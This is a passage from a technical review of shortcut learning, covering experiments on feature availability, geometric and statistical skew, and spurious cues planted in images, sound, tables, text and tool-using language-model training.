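2. It draws a value for each feature from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on the label times a constant μ. A larger μ makes the sign of the value match the label more often. Setting μ to 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.9, and 1.04 gives 0.85.
3. It correlates the random parts of the two values, with a correlation of 0.6 in the main experiments.
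4. It turns each value into a list of 100 numbers by multiplying it by a random direction and an amplification factor. A high factor represents a feature that is large or appears in many parts of the input.
5. It can also bury a feature by passing its list through a random network with one or more layers, which Hermann and colleagues call nesting. It then adds the two lists to form the input.

Amplification and nesting change a feature's availability but not its predictivity.

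After training, Hermann and colleagues test the model on a 30-by-30 grid of combinations of the two features. The reliance score is how closely the model's decisions match the sign of the cue, minus how closely they match the sign of the core feature. It is 1 for a model that follows only the cue, −1 for one that follows only the core feature, and 0 for one that follows both equally.

### Why the score needs a baseline

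Because the core feature is right only 90% of the time, the best possible classifier also makes some use of the cue. Hermann and colleagues find this classifier with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a standard method that is optimal for this kind of data, and subtract its score from the model's. They call the difference the shortcut bias.

The formula for the best classifier gives these values at a core predictivity of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.6:

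| Cue predictivity | Cue weight relative to core weight | Accuracy | Reliance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 92.4% | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.41 | 90.7% | −0.67 |
| 0.80 | 0.09 | 90.1% | −0.94 |
| 0.70 | −0.25 | 90.6% | −0.90 |

In the last row, the best classifier subtracts the cue. The two features share part of their noise, so a weakly predictive cue is useful mainly for cancelling noise in the core feature.

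The baseline also affects what a positive bias means. When the features are equally predictive, any positive bias shows that the model prefers the cue. When the cue's predictivity is 0.85, the bias must exceed 0.67 before the cue influences decisions more than the core feature does. A smaller positive bias shows only that the model uses the cue more than it should.

### What the networks preferred

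Each main experiment used 3,200 training examples and averaged the results over 10 runs. The default model was a fully connected network eight layers deep and 128 units wide, trained to minimize squared error.

When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks preferred the more amplified one. Hermann and colleagues report that with enough amplification, networks can prefer a cue even when it is less predictive than the core feature. Their standard case is a cue with predictivity 0.85 and 64 times the core feature's amplification. The trained model shown in their illustration has a bias of 0.53. At this predictivity, that bias alone would show that the model over-relies on the cue, but not that it prefers the cue, because the core feature would still be slightly ahead. The results held when they changed the correlation between the features to 0.4 or 0.8.

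They then used the same standard case to compare architectures of different depths and widths. The bias grew with depth, but they drew no conclusion about width.

To test the effect of the activation function, which determines how each unit responds to its input, they gave both features a predictivity of 0.9 and made the cue 32 times larger. Networks with the nonlinear ReLU and tanh functions were more biased than linear networks, which stayed nearly unbiased. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias. The difference in feature size was the same for the linear networks, so slower learning of the smaller feature cannot by itself explain the difference in bias.

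Passing the core feature through random layers, which made it harder to extract, also increased the bias. The baseline in that experiment was a classifier with direct access to the two original values, so a model that failed to extract the core feature was scored as preferring the cue.

Hermann and colleagues put the same two features in images, drawing the cue as a circle and the core feature as a square. They coloured each shape according to its feature's value and placed the shapes at random without overlap. They then trained a ResNet-18 on images in which the circle was one to five times its base area of 400 pixels. A larger circle gives no more information about the label, because its colour is the same throughout. But when the two features were equally predictive, the network's bias towards the circle grew with the circle's area. At four times the base area, the network was still biased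 towards the circle when it was less predictive than the square.

On Waterbirds, enlarging the birds, removing patches of background and removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on birds whose background pointed to the wrong class. These changes isolate availability less cleanly than changing the circle's area does, because a larger bird also shows more detail and removing patches also removes information.

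### The kernel account

Hermann and colleagues use the neural tangent kernel (NTK) to explain the difference between linear and nonlinear networks. A very wide network behaves approximately like a method that compares a new input with every training input, using a fixed measure of similarity called the kernel. The kernel breaks down into basic patterns of output called eigenfunctions, and each has an eigenvalue that determines how quickly training fits it.

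In the analysis, a linear network trained on this data has one pattern with a nonzero eigenvalue, which rises steadily along the line between the two class centres. A ReLU network with one hidden layer has two, the same straight-line pattern and a curved one. Rescaling a feature changes the balance between these two patterns. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and μ. By this rule, a cue with predictivity 0.85 becomes more influential than the core feature once its amplification exceeds 1.24 times the core feature's, while a cue with predictivity 0.6 needs about five times.

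The rule gives the direction of the bias but not its size. The difference in sensitivity first appears in the ninth derivative, so it is very small for slight changes in scale. The derivation also replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation and assumes that the examples of each class lie very close to the class centre, whereas the classes in the simulations overlap.

The finding that linear networks are unbiased depends on how the theory measures bias. With only one pattern, rescaling a feature multiplies the whole output by a constant, so the measured sensitivity shows no difference. But the theory's linear predictor weights each original feature by μ times the square of its amplification. If two equally predictive features differ by a factor of two in amplification, the larger one gets four times the weight. On the grid used in the experiments, this predictor would have a shortcut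 bias of 0.75.

The linear models in the experiments are nearly unbiased for a different reason. When examples vary around their class centres, the linear classifier that minimises squared error has the same decision boundary as the baseline, LDA. Amplifying a feature does not move that boundary, because a linear model can offset the larger feature with a smaller weight.

### A bias without large margins

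Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, call the small-spread assumption risky, partly because real data also vary widely within groups. They analyse linear networks on data that form several clusters, with most examples in clusters where the cue agrees with the label. They prove that eigenfunctions aligned with the larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster. Under squared loss, these eigenfunctions also keep more influence after training converges.

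The cow and camel data show how this happens. The majority examples lie along the direction "shape plus background" and the minority examples along "shape minus background". If the classifier fits both directions fully, the background cancels out. Suppose that 90% of examples are in the majority group and each feature also has noise of variance 0.1. Lim and colleagues' formula then implies that the classifier fits the majority direction to 95% of its full strength and the minority direction to only 67%, which leaves a weight of 0.81 on shape and 0.14 on background. A ridge penalty of 0.1 gave the same weights in the noise-free version, because feature noise has the same effect on squared-error regression as a ridge penalty.

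Squared loss doesn't reward large margins, since it penalises any score that differs from the label. Lim and colleagues also add a penalty on the squared score, which is meant to limit margins. Under squared loss, a penalty of strength λ divides every score by 1 + λ and leaves the decision boundary unchanged. Under logistic loss, a very strong penalty moves the boundary to the one that squared loss gives. Lim and colleagues conclude that the max-margin tendency is not the only cause of shortcut learning.

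That conclusion follows from their theorem, but the mechanism does little harm unless the invariant feature is noisy. In the cow and camel example with variance 0.1, the classifier gets more than 99% of new minority examples right. With variance 1, it gets 91% of the majority and 64% of the minority right, but a classifier using shape alone would get 84% of either group right. Limiting margins did work in Puli and colleagues' linear task, where the label feature had the same value in every example of a class.

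### Why the findings on linear models differ

Nagarajan and colleagues prove that linear classifiers can rely on a cue they don't need, while Hermann and colleagues find linear models nearly unbiased. These results are compatible because the two papers use different data and define failure differently.

The classes overlap in Hermann and colleagues' data, so no linear classifier can separate them. The skew theorem and the max-margin rule's bias toward large cues therefore don't apply. Without a penalty on the weights, the cue's size doesn't affect the final linear classifier.

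Without nesting, the simulation also gives a linear model no noise dimensions it could use to memorise individual exceptions. Each input has 100 numbers, but all the inputs lie in a plane determined by the two features.

**Group geometry.** Geometric skew arises when the minority examples are easy to classify by the invariant feature. But in Hermann and colleagues' data, the shared noise makes examples that contradict the cue harder to classify by the core feature than examples that agree with it. With a cue of predictivity 0.85, the core feature averages 1.45 in the direction of the correct label when the cue is right, but only 0.35 when the cue is wrong.

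The skew theorem bounds the cue's weight, and the accompanying experiments test accuracy with the cue reversed. Hermann and colleagues instead measure how much more a model relies on the cue than the best classifier for the training distribution does. If both features have a predictivity of 0.9, that classifier weights them equally and has zero bias by definition. Reversing the cue would still lower its accuracy from 92.4% to 50%, so a classifier that is unbiased in this sense is not necessarily robust to distribution shift.

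The same difference in measures reconciles Hermann and colleagues with Lim and colleagues. A linear model that minimises squared error matches LDA, so Hermann and colleagues would subtract exactly the reliance that Lim and colleagues count as shortcut learning.

### Which of several perfect cues networks choose

Amplification sets availability by hand, but in ordinary images it is not obvious which features are easy to extract. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* by making several cues perfectly predictive at once. A training set might contain only small red squares, medium green ellipses and large blue triangles, with one label for each type. A network could classify them perfectly by size, colour or shape. Only new combinations reveal which cue it uses, such as a small blue ellipse, where each cue points to a different label.

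One study tested four cues (colour, scale, shape and orientation) in images of simple shapes, using three architectures: a fully connected network, a ResNet and a vision transformer. All three relied mainly on colour. The fully connected network and the transformer followed it so closely that their decisions matched the other cues only at the chance rate of one in three. The ResNet also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in decreasing order. When colour was unavailable as a cue, the models relied mainly on scale.

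On photographs of faces, the networks preferred ethnicity to gender and gender to age, though less strongly. None of the three cues fully accounted for the networks' perfect accuracy on the training combinations, which suggests that they also used an unlabelled cue.

Scimeca and colleagues attribute the order of preference to the complexity of the cues. They trained ResNets of different sizes to classify the simple shapes by one cue at a time and recorded the smallest network that reached a training error below 1%. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. For orientation, even the largest network they tried, with 273,000 parameters, did not reach that error. The ResNet preferred the cues in this same order, from fewest parameters to most.

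They also altered the weights of networks that had learned a particular cue, then trained them again. Networks that had learned colour returned to it even after large changes, whereas those that had learned another cue drifted towards colour. Shape was more stable than scale in this test, although networks preferred scale to shape, so the rankings by stability and by preference agree only roughly. The match between preference and complexity is suggestive, but with only four cues it doesn't establish that complexity causes the preference.

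### What the simulations leave out

Researchers set every property of simulated data, so they can trace a difference between two runs to the one property they changed. The results still depend on whatever they held fixed, including the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, varied the amount of data in experiments on images of coloured digits. They treat learning as compression, in which a model takes a fixed number of bits to describe, plus further bits for each label it predicts poorly. If a model that uses the digit takes 1,000 more bits to describe than one that uses the colour, but saves half a bit per example, the digit becomes the better choice after 2,000 examples.

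The networks did switch from colour to digit as the training set grew, and they switched earlier when the colour was less predictive. In a second task, the images also carried complex watermarks that predicted the label better than the digit did. The networks relied on the digit most at an intermediate amount of data, then switched to the watermarks as the data grew. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Marty and colleagues estimated each feature's complexity from how quickly networks learned it alone, so the theory can be used to predict which feature networks will rely on from separate measurements of learning speed. Because this reliance changes with the amount of data, a preference measured at 3,200 examples may not hold at 300,000.

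More data doesn't always help a model learn the more predictive feature within a given training budget. In *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026), each feature is a string of bits whose value depends on whether a hidden half of the bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Longer strings make a feature less available, and random errors make it less predictive.

In one experiment, a perfect feature competed with five short ones that were right only 60% of the time. With 8,000 examples, a fully connected network and a transformer both classified about 99.9% of the training data correctly, but in most settings they failed to use the perfect feature once it had 10 or more bits. Training on fresh examples at every step helped the fully connected network but often made the transformer worse. Across Paren's experiments with single features, transformers handled noise better than fully connected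 networks did, but handled long strings worse. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so architecture alone may not explain the difference.

Training details also affect a network's bias towards particular cues. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) found that adding random noise to images of coloured digits strengthened the bias towards colour, while smaller training batches weakened it. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that changing only the activation function can make a network rely on either half of an image that combines a digit and a photograph. Hermann and colleagues call the bias inevitable for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, but its direction evidently depends on the activation function.

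To apply these results to ordinary photographs, researchers need to measure availability, since nobody has set it. Lim and colleagues propose measuring how closely a set of labels aligns with the top eigenfunctions of a network's kernel. For digits with a patch in the corner, this measure rose with the patch's size, as expected. On Waterbirds, they compared the true labels with "shortcut labels" they had based on the network's own predictions. The shortcut labels scored 0.015 higher on average under the logistic loss, but the standard deviation across five runs was 0.045. The difference was clearer under squared loss, at 0.018 with a standard deviation of 0.008.

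Their test on cats and dogs, with fur colour as the shortcut, shows that availability also depends on the network's earlier training. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch relied mostly on fur colour, which was also the more available cue. Both results reversed for a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet, which includes many photographs of cats and dogs.

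## Cues planted in images and sound

Researchers can add a cue to ordinary photographs, recordings or records, whose invariant features they didn't design. This gives them some of the control they have in simulations, because they can choose how often the cue agrees with the label, how large it is and how many examples contradict it.

Testing for geometric skew requires removing the spurious cue and measuring the norm needed to fit the data without it. Nagarajan and colleagues planted their own cues because it was often unclear what the spurious feature was in the realistic image datasets of the time.

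### Raising the cue's agreement with the label

In one digit experiment, a classifier's accuracy when the cue was reversed fell steadily as the cue's agreement with the label in training rose from 50% to 100%. The cue was +100 or −100, about a tenth of the norm of the whole feature list and roughly 22 times the size of a typical one of the 50,000 features. Accuracy fell in the same way with two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs. Both experiments used max-margin classifiers, which are the end point of training, so slow training can't explain the decline.

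Nagarajan and colleagues drew lines on photographs from all ten CIFAR-10 classes. They put a vertical line through the middle of each of the red, green and blue channels, and a horizontal line through the red channel. Each line could be light or dark, which gives 16 colour combinations, and they assigned one to each class. In training, half the images had their own class's combination, and the other half had one of the other nine classes' combinations, chosen at random. A ResNet classified 84.6% of images correctly under these conditions, but 72.5% when the lines were no longer correlated with the classes.

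A cue that is right half the time is much better than guessing among ten classes, which is right only 10% of the time. The 12-point drop understates how much the lines mattered, because half the images in the first measurement already had the wrong lines. The network must therefore have been at least 24 points more accurate on images with matching lines than on the rest.

Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the drop to geometric skew, since a ResNet's weights have to move further to fit more photographs. The result is consistent with that explanation but doesn't rule out others. Training time was finite, so statistical skew could have contributed. The network also misclassified 15% of images even with the lines available as a cue, so it may have used them for the same reason that a classifier uses a cue when the invariant feature is noisy.

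In another experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues built a strong cue out of many weak ones. They added a second channel to the digit images and set each of its pixels to 0 or 0.1. Each pixel matched the label 55% of the time in one training environment and 60% in the other. At test time no pixel matched the label, and accuracy dropped to 0.

One such pixel barely predicts the label, but at 55% agreement the sum of all 784 identifies it about 99.8% of the time, so the training set contained hardly any images whose sum indicated the wrong class. The test was also much harsher than a reversal of the training correlation. In training, an average of 431 pixels pointed to the right class, 39 more than half. At test time all 784 pointed to the wrong class, ten times as far from an even split.

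### Cues unrelated to the label

A cue can also lower a model's accuracy even when it carries no information about the label. Nagarajan and colleagues added a line to the blue channel of every CIFAR-10 image, whatever its class, and made the line brighter at test time to imitate a camera fault. A ResNet's accuracy fell by about 27 points, to 57.6%, with a spread of 19.5 points across runs.

Their explanation is that the network couldn't separate the line from the picture. To make room for the line, they had compressed the range of the blue channel, which left a copy of the picture at a ninth of its original contrast. That copy helps to identify the object, so the network gives the blue channel some weight. Because of that weight, any change in the line also changes the score. The line never changes in training, so a constant offset can cancel its effect, but the offset no longer cancels it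 when the line gets brighter. This breaks the fifth constraint on easy-to-learn tasks, which requires the cue and the invariant features to be separable.

Several controls support this account. When Nagarajan and colleagues blanked out the picture in the blue channel and left only the line, changing the line's brightness no longer affected accuracy. Training on a mixture of horizontal and vertical lines made the network more robust. Random noise in place of the brighter line did not cause the failure because, they argue, noise doesn't align with the network's learned weights.

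#### Blue and green pets

In another task, Nagarajan and colleagues trained a ResNet to tell cats from dogs in tinted photographs, choosing each tint independently of the animal. They tinted about 99.9% of the 18,000 training images blue and the other 20 or so green. When they tinted all the test images green, the ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 20 points, to 58%, compared with 50% for guessing.

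The animal in these images is correlated with the difference between two colour channels, though nobody looking at them would find a correlation between tint and animal. To tint a picture, the researchers set the red channel to zero and divided a single-channel version of the photograph between the green and blue channels. The table gives the share of the picture's brightness in each of those two channels.

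| Tint | Green channel | Blue channel | Sum | Blue minus green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Green | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | −0.90 |

The sum of the channels is the original picture under either tint, so it is an invariant feature. The difference also shows the animal, but in green images it is a photographic negative. Weights that separate cats from dogs in the difference therefore work on blue images and give the opposite answer on green ones. Their output is the spurious feature, and the blue images are its majority group.

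A linear classifier trained only on blue images shows how large the effect can be. Let *s* be the output of its cat-versus-dog pattern on the original picture. The smallest-norm solution weights each channel in proportion to its brightness, so the sum of the channels contributes 0.5*s* to the score and their difference contributes 0.405*s*. On a green image the difference term changes sign, and the total drops from 0.905*s* to 0.095*s*. The score still moves in the right direction, but so little that a constant offset in the classifier can outweigh it and put most images in one class. This would bring accuracy close to 50%, as in the experiment, whereas a classifier that relied mainly on the reversed difference would score well below 50%.

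The loss shrank when 10% of the training images were green. Nagarajan and colleagues note that the minority has to be much rarer in this task than in Colored MNIST, where colour indicates the label. They attribute this to the size of the cue. Red and green digits are easy to tell apart by colour, which gives a classifier a large signal. Cats and dogs are harder to separate, so the channel difference gives a much smaller signal, and the classifier relies on it only when very few examples contradict it.

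They repeated the test on digits, this time with no exceptions. In training, the first of two channels held more of each digit's brightness. At test time, the second held all of it, and accuracy fell. Networks were much more robust when the training images split the brightness equally between the channels, or when some favoured the first channel and others the second.

### Copying examples to isolate statistical skew

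A small minority group can cause both kinds of skew at once. Nagarajan and colleagues separated these effects by copying images.

1. They took a set of images with no cue.
2. For a control dataset, they used every image twice, once with a cue that agreed with the label and once with a cue that disagreed.
3. For an experimental dataset, they copied the agreeing images until these outnumbered the others by 10 to 1.

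In the control dataset, the two groups contain the same pictures, so fitting either group with the invariant features takes the same norm. The extra copies in the experimental dataset fall exactly on existing points, so they leave the max-margin classifier unchanged. The two datasets therefore have the same geometry and differ only in their counts, so any extra reliance on the cue in the experimental dataset comes from statistical skew.

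The digit version started from 30,000 images, which gave 60,000 examples in the control dataset and 330,000 in the experimental one. Its cue was an extra channel with every pixel either off or on. The CIFAR-10 version gave each of 5,000 photographs all ten combinations of coloured lines, for 50,000 control examples, and copying raised this to 455,000. (These counts give a ratio closer to 9 to 1.)

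In both tasks, networks trained on the experimental dataset were more vulnerable to changes in the cue's size and its agreement with the label. (One sentence in the appendix gives the opposite result for CIFAR-10, but it contradicts the main text and appears to be an error.) If both networks made the same number of passes over their data, the one trained on more copies also took more training steps. More steps should reduce statistical skew, so the extra training is unlikely to explain the result.

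The accuracy of the control network for CIFAR-10 also changed when the lines did. Its training data had no skew of either kind, because every photograph appeared equally often with every combination of lines. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect other causes, specific to how neural networks train and learn representations.

The test with the brighter line suggests one possible reason the control network lost accuracy. Some of its tests used line intensities that were absent from training, and a network can react to an unfamiliar value of a feature even if that feature never carried any information. Whatever the cause, the effect of statistical skew is only the accuracy a network loses under a changed cue beyond what the control network loses.

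### Ten exceptions in a table of people

To test their account outside images, Nagarajan and colleagues used a dataset of 1,892 people with 20 features each, including height, weight and habits. The label was whether a person was in the three lower or the three higher levels of obesity. They chose whether the person mainly used public transport as the cue. They scaled all the features to between −1 and 1.

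In the original data, the cue agreed with the label about 47% of the time, so it was nearly useless. A linear max-margin classifier gave it a weight of 0.008 relative to the norm of all the weights and classified every person in the test set correctly.

They then selected a training set in which the cue agreed with the label for 581 people and disagreed for 10. The relative weight on the cue rose to 0.12. Accuracy was 99.5% on test examples where the cue agreed with the label and 57.2% where it disagreed.

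With a relative weight of 0.12, switching the cue from +1 to −1 moves an example 0.24 towards the boundary, which is enough to misclassify any example that was closer than that. The classes must therefore lie close together for such a small weight to cause so many errors. This fits the condition for geometric skew, and Nagarajan and colleagues confirmed that the norm needed to fit the other features grew with the number of people.

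Selecting people is a less clean test than editing images, because people who use public transport may also differ in age or habits from those who don't. That would break the constraint that the cue is independent of the invariant features within each class. The classifier was trained on only ten people from the group on which it did badly, so some of its errors may come from unfamiliar combinations of the other features. Training on 591 people selected without regard to transport would show how much of the loss comes from the smaller sample alone.

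Nagarajan and colleagues used the same data to isolate statistical skew. They gave both groups the same number of distinct people, then copied majority examples to raise that group's share to 75% or 85% of 500 examples. They trained a linear classifier for up to 10,000 passes, far longer than it took to fit every example. The relative weight on public transport moved only slowly towards its final value near zero, and more slowly at 85% than at 75%.

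### A gap without known correlations

In *Evaluating the Impact of Geometric and Statistical Skews on Out-of-Distribution Generalization Performance*, Lynch, Kaddour and Silva (2022) constructed a dataset without any source of spurious correlation between interpretable factors that they could conceive of. Classifiers were still less accurate on the new distribution than on the training distribution. If geometric and statistical skew fully explained these failures, removing the spurious correlations should have closed that gap.

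This counts against the suggestion that balancing classes and augmenting data carefully would be enough to close the gap, but it doesn't contradict the theorems, which concern linear classifiers on easy-to-learn tasks.

Removing the "interpretable" correlations may also leave others that nobody thought to remove. In the cat and dog task, animal and tint are independent, so a researcher who checked only those two obvious factors would call the data free of spurious correlations and miss the difference between the channels. But the remaining gap need not come from a hidden correlation, since the brighter line reduced accuracy without one. The finding of Lynch and colleagues is compatible with both explanations.

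Generated images can carry planted cues that look more natural than coloured lines. In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues used a text-to-image model to produce photo-realistic pictures with chosen correlations between class and background, then filtered out unsuitable pictures with a captioning model. Their benchmark includes correlations between groups of classes and groups of backgrounds, as well as the usual pairing of one class with one background.

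### Background sounds

A realistic cue is easy to plant in sound, because a recording of someone coughing in a thunderstorm is roughly the sum of a cough and a thunderstorm. In *SpurAudio*, Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026) mixed 38 classes of sound event, such as coughing and chainsaws, with four unrelated background sounds per class. They normally made the background 8 decibels quieter than the event. From 50,116 mixtures, they kept 16,378 that annotators rated as clear.

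The tests use few-shot classification, in which a method receives one or five labelled clips from each of five new classes and then classifies further clips. In matched tasks, the labelled clips and the test clips of a class have the same set of backgrounds. In mismatched tasks, the backgrounds change between the labelled and test clips and can overlap with those of other classes.

The next table gives percentage accuracy with five labelled clips per class. The first method averages each class's labelled clips in the model's internal representation and assigns a test clip to the nearest average. The second, Proto-LP, also uses the similarities among all unlabelled test clips. The first model is a small network trained for the task, and the others are large pretrained models that the researchers left unchanged.

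| Audio model | Nearest average, matched | Nearest average, mismatched | Proto-LP, matched | Proto-LP, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer network | 71.9 | 61.2 | 56.6 | 54.6 |
| CLAP | 95.3 | 87.0 | 97.4 | 95.7 |
| AudioMAE | 93.1 | 80.0 | 97.5 | 95.1 |
| AST | 95.9 | 87.4 | 97.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 94.7 | 85.0 | 98.2 | 96.7 |

With the nearest-average method, larger models are far more accurate than the small one but lose about as many points. Their error rates therefore grow more in proportion, from about 5% to 15% for Qwen2-Audio-7B, compared with 28% to 39% for the four-layer network. Proto-LP makes the gap three to seven times smaller on the large models, so the reliance depends heavily on how a method uses a model's representation.

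A test on clips without backgrounds gives more direct evidence that the background acts as a cue. With the labelled clips unchanged, accuracy was higher on these clips than on those with mismatched backgrounds, but lower than on those with matched backgrounds. Removing the background should make the event easier to hear, so the higher accuracy with matched backgrounds suggests that the methods were using them.

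Abu Ayoub and colleagues attribute the gap to the length of the vectors that represent the clips. Adding a background shortened these vectors considerably but barely changed their direction. They argue that distance-based methods misclassify clips because of this change in length, while methods that compare only directions avoid the error.

Their results support this only partly. Matched and mismatched clips both contain backgrounds, so shortening that affects all mixtures can't by itself explain the difference between them. A method called Baseline++, which compares directions, also lost 9 to 12 points on the four large models, about as much as the nearest-average method.

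#### Making the background stronger

The gap between matched and mismatched accuracy grew as the researchers made the background louder, both with one labelled clip per class and with five. Loudness changes the size of the cue, not how often the cue occurs with a class, although the researchers call it the strength of the spurious correlation. A louder background makes the cue more available, but it also partly drowns out the event, which makes the invariant feature less available. The experiment can't separate these effects.

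In a harder version of the mismatched test, every background that accompanied one class in the labelled clips also appeared in test clips from all the other classes. Accuracy fell further for all the methods. The larger drop doesn't show that the methods had come to rely more on the background, because this version made the background more misleading at test time. It also replaced many of the backgrounds with different sounds, which may have affected the difficulty.

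More labelled clips generally improved accuracy but widened the gap, which levelled off as the number of clips approached ten. The additional clips had the same pairings of event and background, so they added evidence for the cue but no exceptions to it. Abu Ayoub and colleagues acknowledge that their mixtures lack room effects and other features of real recordings, so the gaps may differ in size when event and background are recorded together.

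### Agreement, size and the number of exceptions

When a cue agrees with the label more often, the training set usually contains fewer exceptions. In a training set of 1,000 images with a two-valued cue, 90% agreement leaves 100 exceptions, and 99% leaves 10. The steady decline in the digit experiment therefore also reflects having fewer distinct exceptions.

The copying experiments change the minority's share while keeping every distinct exception. In the digit task, all 30,000 exceptions remained, but their share fell from 50% to 9%, and the network relied more on the cue. So when training time is finite, the share of exceptions matters even if their number stays the same. The obesity data show both effects in the same kind of model. Even the max-margin classifier used the cue when there were 10 distinct exceptions, but not when each group had equally many distinct people. In the second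 case, some reliance remained only because training was unfinished.

The size of a cue matters both in training and at test time. In training, the max-margin rule favours large cues, which helps explain why the faint channel difference in the cat and dog images did the most harm when exceptions made up only 0.1% of the data. The coloured lines did harm even though half the images were exceptions. Those exceptions were spread over nine wrong combinations, so each combination still appeared with its own class far more often than with any other.

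For a given weight on the cue, a larger change in the cue at test time moves the score further. The brighter line caused errors this way even though it was uncorrelated with the label, and the weak pixels did so when all 784 of them switched to match the opposite label. A model that relies only modestly on a cue can therefore suffer a severe loss of accuracy if the test changes the cue drastically.

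None of these experiments independently varies the cue's agreement with the label, the cue's size and the number of distinct exceptions on the same images. They show the direction of each effect, but not, for example, how many new exceptions would offset a cue twice as large.

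## Cues planted in text, preference data and agent training

Experiments from 2026 plant cues, some as small as one extra word, in the data used to train language models. Some of these experiments use labelled texts, as the image experiments used labelled pictures. Others use signals such as people's choices between two answers or rewards for completing a task, rather than conventional labels.

### Three ways a correlation arises in text

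In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) sorted planted cues by the process that links them to the label and compared ordinary training with IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, on each kind. Their task included an example of each process, using Amazon book reviews that readers had rated helpful or unhelpful.

- **Label-generated cue.** The label produces the cue. The researchers first made 20% of the training labels wrong, then inserted the word "moon" or "sun" before common words such as "the" and "of", choosing the word according to the label.
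- **Confounding.** A hidden variable influences both the label and the cue. They assigned each review a hidden class, changed about a fifth of the labels to match it, and inserted a word that indicated the hidden class.
- **Selection bias.** The way examples enter the dataset creates the correlation. They left the reviews unedited but mostly kept helpful reviews with four or five stars and unhelpful ones with one or two.

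For label-generated cues and selection bias, the cue agreed with the label in 70% of examples in one training environment, 90% in the other and 0% at test time. For confounding, the inserted word indicated the wrong hidden class in 1% of examples in one training environment, 10% in the other and 100% at test time.

Grunenwald and colleagues used DistilBERT, a small language model that turns each text into 768 numbers. They left the model unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on these numbers. The table gives test accuracy, in per cent, for ordinary training and then for IRM. The news task has four topics, and the other two have two classes each.

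| Process | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated cue | 11.7 → 67.2 | 41.7 → 79.8 | 14.7 → 72.8 |
| Confounding | 50.1 → 63.8 | 24.4 → 69.9 | 62.2 → 69.1 |
| Selection bias | 54.4 → 72.1 | 75.6 → 83.6 | 20.9 → 70.1 |

IRM did better in all nine cases, but scored 2 to 12 percentage points lower on data resembling the training data. The result for confounding is less certain than it appears in the table, because ordinary training beat IRM there in a separate search for the best penalty strength. It did so on all three datasets, at every penalty and every level of label noise. With 20% of the news labels wrong, for example, ordinary training scored 81.4% and the best version of IRM scored 78.3%. Grunenwald and colleagues nevertheless write that IRM consistently did better in this search.

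The search also shows how much the wrong labels contributed. With label-generated cues in the news articles, ordinary training scored 80.7% when all the training labels were right and 30.9% when a quarter were wrong. The cue in the news task was therefore harmful mostly because the invariant feature had become noisy. With correct labels, IRM at the penalty used in the main experiments scored only 73.3%. On book reviews and film descriptions, ordinary training scored only 41.2% and 51.6% even with correct labels, so wrong labels can't explain those failures, although 768 numbers may not capture everything that makes a review helpful.

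Grunenwald and colleagues also varied the difference between the two environments while keeping the cue's average agreement with the label at 85%. IRM tended to improve as the difference grew, and even a small difference often helped. This test isolates the effect of the difference better than the Colored MNIST experiment of Zhou and colleagues, where more varied environments also weakened the cue in the pooled data.

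They report that IRM fails if the hidden variable's influence on the label differs between environments, because there is then no stable relation to find. A change in class proportions can also cause problems, because it changes the best prediction. If thrillers become more common, the same description is more likely to belong to a thriller, even though people describe thrillers the same way as before. The experiments avoided this problem by keeping the classes balanced.

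#### Gender and actors' names

Two further experiments used cues that carry meaning of their own. In one, a model had to tell two professions apart from short biographies, and the cue was the person's gender. Grunenwald and colleagues resampled the biographies so that the person's gender was the more common one for their profession in 99% of one training environment, 80% of the other, and none of the test set. They also mislabeled a quarter of the training examples. Across ten pairs of professions, average test accuracy was 43.4% with ordinary training and 78.8% with IRM.

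Ordinary training averaged 28.3% accuracy on the five most similar pairs of professions and 58.4% on the five least similar. This fits the idea that a model relies more on a cue when the invariant feature is harder to extract. IRM raised accuracy on attorneys and paralegals from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still slightly worse than guessing.

To plant a cue in film reviews, the researchers replaced an existing name with Morgan Freeman or Adam Sandler in 5% of the training reviews. Freeman's name appeared in positive reviews and Sandler's in negative ones, always in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. A misleading name lowered the ordinary model's accuracy from 75.9% to 57.4%. With a strong IRM penalty, accuracy fell less, from 71.6% to 67.1%.

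That smaller drop combines two opposite effects. Under the strong penalty, a misleading name lowered accuracy by 14.8 points on negative reviews but raised it by 5.1 points on positive reviews. For positive reviews, the model had reversed its response to the name instead of learning to ignore it.

### A formatting cue that triggers a web search

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the results of its actions. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model that could search the web or run Python code. The training set had 500 factual questions, which benefit from searching, and 500 mathematics questions, which benefit from code. The model received a reward only for a correct final answer.

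They attached a cue to every factual question and to none of the mathematics questions, and trained a separate model for each cue. They then gave each model the same mathematics questions with and without its cue. The table shows how often the models searched without the cue and then with it, in per cent. DeepMath contains difficult problems, and GSM8K contains school-level ones.

| Cue | DeepMath | GSM8K |
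|---|---|---|
| Instruction to put the final answer between tags | 1.7 → 23.4 | 0.0 → 9.5 |
| Imitation of a web-index reference | 2.7 → 22.6 | 0.9 → 40.1 |
| The tag "REFERENCE" | 1.8 → 9.5 | 1.2 → 21.3 |

Before this training, the model searched on at most 0.4% of these questions, with or without a cue. Training without a cue raised the rate to at most 3.9%, so the models must have learned the association from the planted cues.

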